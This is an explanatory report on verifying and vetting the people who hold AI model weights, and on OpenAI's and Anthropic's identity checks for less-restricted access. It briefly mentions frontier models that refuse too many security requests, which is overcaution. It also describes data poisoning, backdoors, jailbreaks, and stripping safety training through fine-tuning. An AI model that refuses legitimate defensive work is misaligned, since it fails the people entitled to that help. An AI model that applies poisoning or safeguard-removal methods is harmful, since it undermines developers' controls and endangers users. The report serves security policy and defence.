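# Verifying the identity of developers and operators before they gain control over AI model weights

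## What control over model weights is, and what it means to verify a person

A trained large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Most people who use a leading model never have access to this file. They type into a website, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer is sent back. A much smaller group works behind the website, made up of the developers who train and modify the model and the operators who run the machines that store it. Weight custodians are the members of this group who can read, move, change or release the weights, alone or with others.

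Verifying a custodian's identity means establishing that the person is the real individual named on the application before they get control over the weights. Employers and banks make similar checks every day, but a mistake about one person with control over weights may be permanent, because the developer cannot shut down a copy that person has taken. AI companies also check outsiders who ask for an account with fewer restrictions. That case is easy to confuse with this one, but it differs because the developer can close the account.

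### Why nobody can call back a copy

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the large expense of training it and pays only the small cost of running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights.

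The developer's safeguards give no protection once someone has stolen the weights. The developer can see a customer's requests, filter the answers and close the account, but it can do none of this when a thief runs the model on other machines. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights.

In February 2023, Meta sent LLaMA, then a frontier model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's approval determined who received the model from Meta, but not who could get further copies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. RAND sees no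 value in guarding individual copies of weights that a developer has deliberately published, so the question of custody concerns only closed models.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND expects this size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but would have to copy its weights to take them.

### Corrupting a model without stealing it

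During a training run, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. A person who can change the data, code or settings of the run can damage the model without copying it. Hurel and colleagues call this model manipulation. The attacker may poison the data by adding examples that teach the model something false or harmful, or insert a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Someone with enough access can also change the safety controls directly.

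Hurel and colleagues contrast this with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Manipulating a model changes it for every later user, while a jailbreak leaves it unchanged and lasts only until the session ends.

Theft and sabotage need different defences. Limiting how much data can leave the building slows a thief but does not keep poisoned examples out. Thiergart adds that covert sabotage can be very hard to detect and may have only a gradual effect at first. An engineer who is not permitted to download the weights may therefore need to be checked as closely as one who is. This is easy to miss because RAND's study covered only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, not the integrity of the model.

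### From an ordinary account to custody

Between the public and the custodians lie several kinds of access. Every kind in this table except the ordinary account counts as privileged access.

| Access | What the holder can do | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Send requests and receive answers, with all safeguards on | The public and business customers |
| Account with reduced safeguards | Get answers that the developer withholds from ordinary accounts | People and organisations the developer has approved, for instance through a trusted access programme |
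| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on one's own examples, on the developer's servers | Business customers, researchers, some evaluators |
| Outside evaluator's access | Test a model, often before release, sometimes with a view of its inner workings | Bodies such as METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Work with a model before the developer has decided on its release | The developer's own staff |
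| Permission to change a training run | Alter the data, code or settings that produce the weights | Research and engineering staff |
| Custody of weights | Read, move, change or release the file | Staff who run the storage and computing systems, and anyone else with a copy |

In the first three rows, and usually in the next two, the person works through the developer's own systems rather than directly on the file, so the developer can log what the person does and end the access. In the last two rows, the person acts on the model itself.

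The order is rough, and outside evaluators fit it least well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system. Hurel and colleagues include reading and rewriting the weights in this level, and an evaluator with those rights is a weight custodian who works for another organization. Charnock and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as part of white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues allow it at the grey-box level.

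Few evaluators receive the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers often restrict them to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks; Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can also let evaluators run some of the deeper tests through an interface, without giving them the weights. Employees can likewise work through interfaces that resist copying, since RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the full file. In May 2025, however, Thiergart said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Researchers who keep weights this way are custodians of them, whatever their job title.

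Even an ordinary account can allow someone to train an imitation of a model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated questioning. Hurel and colleagues, who report the case, note that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's interface, not a break-in. Distillation does not give the account holder the original weights, and a developer that notices the pattern of questioning can cut off the accounts.

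RAND's 2024 report also introduced the five-level scale that people in the field use to rate a developer's defences against theft. In Thiergart's summary, a developer at the first level can hold off amateurs; at the third, cybercrime syndicates or insiders (people who misuse their legitimate access); and at the fifth, a state that has made the company a priority target. Where the companies stand is mostly guesswork. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force working towards the fifth level, thought in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing level two and moving to three, while a few might have begun on level four and some were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and "not publicly stated anywhere". It is now more than a year old. If it was right, most developers were only then reaching the level that takes insiders into account, and until they reach it, their security depends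 heavily on whom they let in.

### One applicant, four checks

Much of the vocabulary for verifying people comes from the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) published by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST wrote them mainly for online services that deal with outside users, but they also cover federal employees who log in to government systems. Private companies may adopt the guidelines, which do not cover national security systems.

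Suppose an AI company hires an engineer to maintain the storage system that holds its model weights. The company knows the engineer by a name, a CV and a face from a video call. Identity proofing links these to one particular living person.

Once the company knows who she is, it vets her by checking whether anything in her past, finances or connections suggests that she would misuse the access, or that somebody could force her to. Proofing has to come first because investigating the wrong person's record is worthless, but it doesn't establish whether she can be trusted. The proofing volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) puts decisions about a person's suitability outside its scope.

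The company then decides what she may do, which is called authorisation. It might let her replace disks and move encrypted files but not read the weights. Even if she is honest and correctly identified, the company can get this wrong by giving her more access than her job needs.

The fourth check, authentication, happens every time the engineer logs in. NIST recognises three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a device with a cryptographic key; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Two passwords count as one kind. The system confirms that whoever is logging in controls the credentials attached to her account, but it does not recheck her passport, so a thief who has both her key and her PIN can log in as her. Hurel and colleagues describe an attack of this type that Google's threat intelligence group reported in August 2025. The attackers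 stole the digital tokens that a chatbot called Drift used to log in to customers' Salesforce systems, then used them to take large volumes of company data.

An outsider who applies for an account with reduced safeguards may go through the same four checks. A mistake in that case usually does less harm, because the developer can still monitor the account and close it.

### How proofing works

Temoshok and colleagues break proofing into three steps. In the first, resolution, the checker collects documents and basic facts until they single out one person among all those the service deals with. The facts must include a government identifier, such as a passport or social security number, and should include name, date of birth and an address. In the second, validation, the checker finds out whether the documents are genuine and the facts correct, for example by scanning a document's security features,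 checking the digital signature on a chip or comparing the facts with an authoritative record. The third is verification in the narrow sense of matching the applicant to the evidence, for example by comparing her face with the photograph or sending a code to an address already on record.

Each step stops a different kind of fraud. Validation should catch a forged passport. A stolen passport is genuine and its details match the records, so it passes validation unless someone has reported the theft. If nobody has, only comparing the carrier's face with the photograph can catch the fraud.

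How strictly the checker must do all this depends on which of three identity assurance levels applies. NIST leaves the choice to the organisation, which is supposed to assess its own risks first. The levels are based on whether evidence is graded fair, strong or superior. An account with a bank or phone company that had to identify its customers can count as fair evidence. Strong evidence must carry a photograph or other biometric and come from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, must also carry a cryptographic signature and come from an issuer that enrolled the holder in an attended session.

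At level 1 the applicant needs one piece of evidence. The checker compares the basic facts with a credible source and confirms the applicant's link to the evidence. A code sent to a phone number can be enough to confirm that link. The process can run entirely online without a human checker. NIST intends level 1 to stop mass automated sign-ups, invented identities and the use of leaked personal data. The previous edition required no proofing at level 1, and older summaries describe it that way.

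Level 2 requires one piece of superior evidence, or two pieces of which at least one is strong. When the session is remote or unattended, the checker must match the applicant to every piece. Level 2 checks can also happen entirely online, and they do not require automated face matching, because a code mailed to a confirmed home address is enough. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that relatives and close associates can intercept such a letter. Level 2 should limit both mass and targeted attacks, as well as basic forgery and document theft.

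Level 3 requires no stronger documents than level 2, but the applicant must also attend a supervised session on site, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a kiosk that the checking body controls. The agent takes a fingerprint, face image or other biometric sample, which the checking body keeps. The applicant also receives the first login credential on site. If that happens on another day, the checking body compares a fresh sample with the stored one so that nobody else can collect the credential. The text is inconsistent: the detailed rules require a match with the strongest document, but the summary table requires a match with all of them. NIST intends this level to counter advanced forgery and more skilled deception. It seems the natural choice for somebody about to take custody of weights, since one supervised meeting per person takes little effort when the group is small.

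An applicant without the usual documents may be able to go before a trusted referee, a trained agent who decides such cases.

None of the three levels guarantees that an impostor will fail the check. NIST describes each level by the attacks it should limit and gives no overall rate at which false applicants get through. NIST also calls it impractical to design levels that cover every risk an organisation will face. One such risk is corrupt staff inside the checking body, which Temoshok and colleagues leave to ordinary computer security. The levels also don't cover what happens after the check. If our engineer passes at level 3 and a foreign intelligence service starts to blackmail her two years later, the proof of her identity will still be valid.

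## The case for vetting weight custodians like holders of security clearances

A foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights can send a qualified engineer to apply under her own name, or bribe or threaten someone the company has already hired. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists candidate placement, bribery and extortion among the ways into an AI company. Identity proofing blocks none of them, because the employee really is who she claims to be.

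People who worry most about this threat want custodians to go through something like the security clearance process, which the US government uses to decide who may see classified information. Investigators check an applicant's background, officials decide whether to trust her, and the checks continue as long as she has access. On this view, proof of identity only establishes whom to investigate.

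Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that Chinese state talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, and that Chinese citizens face prison under a 2017 law if they refuse to help their government. A technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Some recruits don't know who is behind the offer either, so an honest answer in an interview can still be wrong. Lyons's organisation, the 2430 Group, works with firms to counter economic espionage, and he gave no figures for AI companies, so his testimony is better evidence of how recruitment works than of how often it happens at AI developers.

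*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest plan for acting on this view, though it is only a first draft (version 0.1, March 2026). SL5 is the top level of RAND's scale, and the draft considers an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves, since a thief could use them to make better models. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that either endorses the text.

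### Five levels of sensitivity

Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for weight custodians. The level depends on what the position gives access to. The company reviews the level every year, or sooner if the duties change.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
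| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the applicant and her referees | Also giving notice of travel, and the rules on dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

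The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and criminal record. Thiergart and colleagues call it a "Private SF-86" because the company may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use.

The draft leaves the grounds for refusing someone to a separate framework document. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis from mid-2026, suggests that companies adapt the government's SEAD-4 guidelines for the most sensitive roles. The factors in those guidelines include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

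### One engineer, from job offer to departure

Suppose the engineer from the previous section, who will maintain the storage system, will work unescorted in the rooms where the weights are kept. The company therefore rates her position SenL-5 before making her an offer.

The draft adds no new rule for verifying a person's identity. Its only entry on identification and authentication concerns AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and this version covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, so the catalogue's existing rules on verifying people's identities still apply.

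A prospective custodian fills in the disclosure form. An interviewer then questions her and people who know her about her character and reliability. If she starts work before the vetting ends, the company must restrict her provisional access with compensating controls. Once she passes, she signs the custodian's agreement, which she must sign again every year, after each rescreening, and whenever its terms change.

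She can now enter what the draft calls a Red Zone, a hardened area that houses every system with a network path to the protected models. The entrance is a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, where she gives more than one proof of identity while sensors check that nobody has followed her in. Her access is unescorted, but two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-4 colleague or a visiting repair technician needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

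Even an insider cannot use the weights freely. Systems that use them directly sit in an isolated part of the network called a Weight Enclave, where nobody may write and run code on the spot and every program must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Operations on the weights also require dual authorisation involving at least one SenL-5 custodian.

The company continues to monitor her. Staff at the lowest levels undergo periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at her level the company intensively monitors what she does on the most restricted systems. A team of security, legal and personnel staff can suspend her access if warning signs appear. If an intelligence service starts to blackmail her two years into the job, this monitoring is the company's best chance of noticing. The next rescreening might reveal a new debt or an unreported foreign contact, but it could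 be a year away.

Thirteen months is still a short interval by government standards. The federal cloud-security rules reproduced in Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* call for reinvestigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret and the fifteenth for confidential. But government investigators can see more records than the company can, and its more frequent checks partly make up for that.

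The draft restricts what a custodian may do after she resigns, but it has no entry of its own on ending her access, which again falls to NIST's general catalogue. Under that catalogue, the employer disables her account within a period it chooses, revokes her credentials, holds an exit interview and collects keys and badges. Even a day is a long time for someone who can walk into the weight rooms, so a developer that adopts SL5 would do well to set the limit in hours or less. After her access ends, she still knows how the defences work and which former colleagues are short of money, and both would interest a foreign intelligence service.

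### What a private employer cannot look up

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they doubt that it is strong enough. Their first open question is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 or whether the government has to take part.

If the engineer is a planted agent, her employers abroad can prepare her answers and supply her referees. A private company can ask every question on the SF-86, but it cannot check the answers against intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to a company mainly risks losing the job. Private vetting should work better against an applicant with an undisclosed debt or a record of misconduct than against an agent whom a state has prepared for years, which is the kind of adversary SL5 is meant to defend against.

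The working copy of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two options. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates custodians and decides who passes. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it would require the government's cooperation and possibly new legal authority, and government rules on reinvestigation would replace the 13-to-18-month cycle. The second is the five-level industry scheme, which companies can run themselves, though the task force says it too would benefit greatly from information the government holds.

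In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026.

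The offer is limited so far. Companies do not have to accept it, and the memorandum does not define the assistance, which could range from advice on a questionnaire to a search of intelligence files. A presidential memorandum also cannot create the new statutory authority that the task force thinks a full partnership may need.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. Vetting could then draw on records that private checks lack, without disclosing them to the company. But an engineer could lose a job on grounds that neither she nor her employer is allowed to see, so the arrangement would need an appeal to someone who can see them.

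### What California law allows

Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where a law on investigative consumer reports limits how an employer may look into someone's character, reputation and way of life. Under section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code, an employer that wants such a report from an outside agency must first notify the person in writing, in a document containing only that notice. The notice must name the agency and describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and the person must then agree in writing. If the person ticks a box asking for a copy, the employer must send it within three business days of receiving the report.

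This law lets an employer commission a check for foreign influence, but not keep the check secret from the candidate. Lyons told the Senate that the law in effect prevents companies from making such checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. That overstates what the statute does. Disclosure is harmless and fair for most applicants, but a planted agent would learn what the investigators meant to look for and, a few days later, what they had found.

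Two provisions reduce this problem. An older text of the California Civil Code (2009) let people inspect the agency's files on them but allowed the agency to withhold some of its sources, at least until the matter reached court. The notice and consent rules also do not apply when an employer commissions a report because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. This exception helps with a custodian whose behaviour has raised suspicion, but not with a new applicant.

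Financial checks face fewer obstacles. California permits credit checks for jobs with access to proprietary or confidential information, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), and a weight custodian's job would seem to qualify. Monitoring after hiring is less settled. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the monitoring they describe is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

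Lyons wants Congress to override state laws of this kind so that companies, particularly in technology, can check their employees for foreign ties. Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to particular procedures and defined sensitive AI roles. Nevo also thinks exceptions to employment law may be necessary and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. The narrower override is better justified, because secrecy is meant to prevent the damage a few people could do with the weights, and that is no reason to take away an ordinary employee's right to see her own file.

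### What developers have promised

Developers' public commitments fall well short of this scheme. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets security rules for its more dangerous models, at first made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its changelog, Anthropic widened the exception on 14 May 2025 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

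Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an insider's sophistication by access. Insiders were sophisticated if they had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and basic if they had neither. A new storage engineer with such access would count as sophisticated, however little she knew about espionage. The standard therefore covered the risk from employees without access to the weights, but not the risk from weight custodians.

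Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that the company applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 that same month. Because Anthropic's public promise made an exception for custodians, outsiders could not hold the company to any particular level of protection against them, though it may have vetted them anyway. Anthropic replaced this policy with a rewritten third version in February 2026, and it is unclear whether the exception survived, so the 2025 wording should not be quoted as current.

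Nevo found little more in the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only the second level of RAND's scale, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Security Level 5 (SL5) task force, likewise concedes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the industry's best current practice does not reach SL5.

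### Cost, delay and lost talent

Supporters of clearance-style vetting usually answer the complaint about cost by pointing out that it would affect few people. Under Just Security's version, for example, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous capabilities would face a closer review of their foreign contacts, and only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous investigation.

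The SL5 draft would cost much more. Everyone, including SenL-1 staff with basic corporate access, fills in the long disclosure form and goes through it again at least every 18 months. The top level would grow too. Any terminal connected to the protected network must be inside a Red Zone, where anyone below SenL-5 needs a constant escort. A developer would have to clear many of its researchers to the custodian's level or pay for escorts. A single room staffed around the clock in three shifts would need at least six SenL-5 holders a day, not counting escorts or holiday cover.

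This money buys nothing a customer can see. Lyons says that executives regard counterintelligence as a cost because a theft may take years to hurt the company's earnings, and he proposes a tax credit. Nevo argues more broadly that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and that it puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. If so, the cost objection is a stronger argument against leaving each company to act alone than against vetting. The potential loss is also large. Lyons told the Senate that the US firm American Superconductor lost over a billion dollars in market value after a Chinese customer recruited one employee to hand over source code.

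Delay is a harder objection to answer. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), a senator who had worked on clearance reform for almost a decade said people waited "way too long" under the old system, which the reforms were meant to replace. That system was designed in the 1940s and 1950s, and investigators did nearly everything on paper and in person. Still, a developer that relies on the government for vetting can't control how long it takes, and an engineer with another job offer may not wait.

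Private vetting avoids the government's queue, but timing is still a problem. The task force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can design rooms and order hardware in advance, but vetting results go out of date and vetted staff leave. To be ready in six months, it would have to start vetting its likely custodians now and keep rescreening them, even if it never switched SL5 on. That seems worth doing for the people who already have access to the weights, but it is harder to justify for a whole research staff.

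The objection about lost talent is that vetting could drive away foreign researchers, some of whom might then work for China, whose spies it was meant to keep out. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates how many would count as foreign under US rules. Just Security also cites a survey in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

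Just Security and Lyons both reply that vetting should judge a person's contacts and conduct, and that nationality alone should not decide the outcome. Lyons adds that Chinese nationals are often the recruiters' first victims, because the recruiters pressure their families. Individual vetting is also gentler than the likely alternative of excluding people by nationality. Just Security reports that in June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to shut its own foreign employees out of two models for more than two weeks.

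The burden would still fall unevenly. A custodian whose parents live in Shanghai has more contacts to report and more travel to announce than one whose parents live in Ohio, even if nobody suspects her of anything. Investigators will also find it harder to check a childhood address or first employer abroad, especially in a country whose government is the suspected adversary. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled what counts as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or for staff in overseas offices. Until they do, a company that follows the draft could reject foreign engineers only because it cannot finish checking them.

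## The case for verified accounts and graded access

Most people who need a powerful model never need its weights. A security researcher who wants help finding flaws in her company's software can get it through an account. Supporters of verified accounts therefore think the developer can manage such users without anything like a security clearance. The developer can verify who the researcher is, give her as much capability as her work justifies, monitor her use and close the account if she abuses it.

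Verifying customers helps prevent misuse of a model, but not theft of its weights. One of the developer's own storage engineers could still steal them, even if the developer had checked every customer's passport. Vetting engineers, even perfectly, wouldn't stop the developer from selling an account to a criminal who then used the model to break into a hospital's network.

### What hosting the model makes possible

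A developer that hosts a model can limit how fast anyone may send requests, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, none of which works on a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections from a closed model by fine-tuning it through the provider's interface. Hosting therefore does not rule out this attack, but the provider can notice it and cut off the account.

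Closing an account stops further requests, but the customer keeps every answer already received, including any working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The more damage a single answer can do, the more the developer has to rely on checking people before giving them access.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use small teaching models, even anonymously, and download their weights. More capable models for research and development would require registration and, towards the top of the tier, proof of identity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through hosted interfaces or structured agreements that record all use. A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use, or declared purpose and safety record, so a company could not offer a powerful autonomous agent anonymously by calling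 it educational.

Toh and Jain want an independent body to assign the tiers. In existing schemes, the company that sells access also decides who gets it.

### Why OpenAI began to ask who its users are

The most developed of these schemes started on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrated the problem with a request to find vulnerabilities in code. The same request might come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them, so the model either fails the programmer by refusing or helps the attacker by answering. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

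Knowing who sent the request gives the developer somebody to hold responsible and some evidence beyond the request's wording. That evidence is indirect, since a passport does not show who owns the code.

In April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automated decisions, on the grounds that no central authority should decide who gets to defend themselves. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests, which can look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, found the announcement hard to follow and had missed the February launch.

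The scheme now comes under Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity professionals that OpenAI launched in May. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers, Blue and Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that the company also planned to make it harder for people to join without authorisation. By late November 2026, the tiers worked as follows.

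| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone | General models with standard safeguards; no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

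Neither tier removes every safeguard. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers.

Graded access puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue access, and individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few have it as an exception. The criteria have also become less mechanical than the April announcement suggested. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use, but also the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Checking documents cannot establish that ability, so someone at OpenAI is to some extent judging which defenders' work is important.

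### How an individual gets in

OpenAI's more general checks apply to developers who connect their own software to its models through an application programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some models and features require a check of the business, a check of a person, or both. For the business check, the company supplies its legal name, address and, if asked, a registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. The company may also have to show that its employee is authorised to handle the application.

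For the personal check, the applicant photographs an original government ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open several accounts with one passport. Passing this check does not give access to Daybreak, which requires a separate application.

Suppose our security researcher applies for Daybreak Blue as an individual. Before OpenAI lets her start the identity check, she needs a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone.

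An outside company, Persona, runs that check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check uses a government ID, know-your-customer checks (which banks use to establish who a client is) and other signals, such as the condition of her device. OpenAI then reviews the application and may still refuse it. If OpenAI approves her, she must also switch Daybreak on before making a request, because it is off by default.

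This check may be fairly modest by NIST's standards. A driver's licence and a selfie would fall short of level 2 unless the know-your-customer check supplied a second piece of evidence, and a photograph of a passport does not capture the digital signature on its chip. That may be acceptable for an account that OpenAI can close, but it would be a poor way to identify someone about to gain control of model weights.

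### Why the researcher needs a key as well as a passport

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website holds the public key, and the private key stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The user never types a secret that a fake website could collect.

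OpenAI requires that the private key never leave the physical device and that the device prove its make and model when the user registers it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not meet these requirements.

The passkey and the identity check protect against different attackers. If a criminal applies in the researcher's name with a forged licence, only the identity check can stop him, because he can buy a security key as easily as she can. If the real researcher passes the check and a criminal later tricks her into revealing her password, only the passkey keeps him out. Neither helps if she lends a colleague her security key and PIN.

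OpenAI introduced the rule in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* (2026) reported that individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use Advanced Account Security from 1 June 2026. Biometric Update reported that individual members needed a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. OpenAI's help page later listed a deadline of 1 October for existing members, so the company may have extended the deadline.

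Physically tapping a security key shows that somebody holding the key has logged in, and OpenAI's models can then work for hours or days by themselves. Yubico, which makes security keys, therefore went too far when it claimed that a tap ensures that a verified human has authorised an AI system's high-consequence actions. The June report reproduced the announcement in which Yubico made this claim.

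Attackers who can't get past a login often try to trick the help desk instead, so OpenAI no longer lets its support staff reset these accounts. A researcher who loses her keys must use a recovery key saved earlier and then wait 48 hours. If she has lost the recovery key too, she may lose the account permanently. Her Daybreak approval can also lapse if she turns off the security setting or no longer has a qualifying physical key registered. To regain approval, she must prove her identity again, which would also obstruct a thief who had taken over the account and removed her key.

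OpenAI has already found at least one technical fault in its identity verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their holders to reapply. On its help page, OpenAI does not explain the fault or say how many people it affected. But the company could at least suspend the doubtful accounts while it checked them again.

### When the customer is a company

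According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company that wants Daybreak fills in a form, and Persona then contacts a named employee to verify the business. OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides which tier and models it may use. The company's administrators then turn Daybreak on for particular employees or software projects.

For company customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of each individual and rely on the employer to know its own staff. It may therefore never see the passport of the person using the model. The strongest models are available only to company customers, so an individual on the weaker Blue tier may face a closer personal check than an employee with access to GPT-6 Cyber.

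This is easier to accept because a company has a contract and a reputation to lose, and its administrators know who works there. OpenAI also adds technical restrictions as the risk rises. Companies with Red access must route logins through single sign-on, which lets an employer cut off a departing employee in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved network addresses by default. These measures make a stolen login harder to use from outside, but they do little about a dishonest employee who works from the office.

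Monitoring how companies use the models is harder than deciding which ones to give access. Some customers ask OpenAI to keep no record of their requests. In April, the company warned that it might limit its more permissive models where it could not see how people used them, particularly on other firms' platforms. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI keeps control over who gets access, though it may see less of what they do afterwards.

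### Anthropic's checks

By June 2026 Anthropic was also using Persona, for what it called a few use cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. They need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes under five minutes. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

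Anthropic requests evidence similar to what OpenAI requests, but for broader reasons, which include preventing abuse, enforcing its usage rules and meeting legal obligations. Daybreak's check, by contrast, supports a decision to relax particular safeguards. Passing Anthropic's check shows who a user is, but does not imply that Anthropic trusts her with anything more dangerous.

Because both companies rely on Persona, they may share its mistakes. Someone who finds a forged document that Persona's system accepts could try it at both.

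### Matching the check to the danger

OpenAI's tiers are a version of differential access, a broader strategy of releasing AI capabilities in a way that favours defenders over attackers. A developer following this strategy first tests the model on different kinds of cyber work and rates its skill at each, from none to that of a well-funded state. The developer treats the model according to its highest rating, so a model that is excellent at breaking into networks gets the stricter treatment even if it is mediocre at most other tasks.

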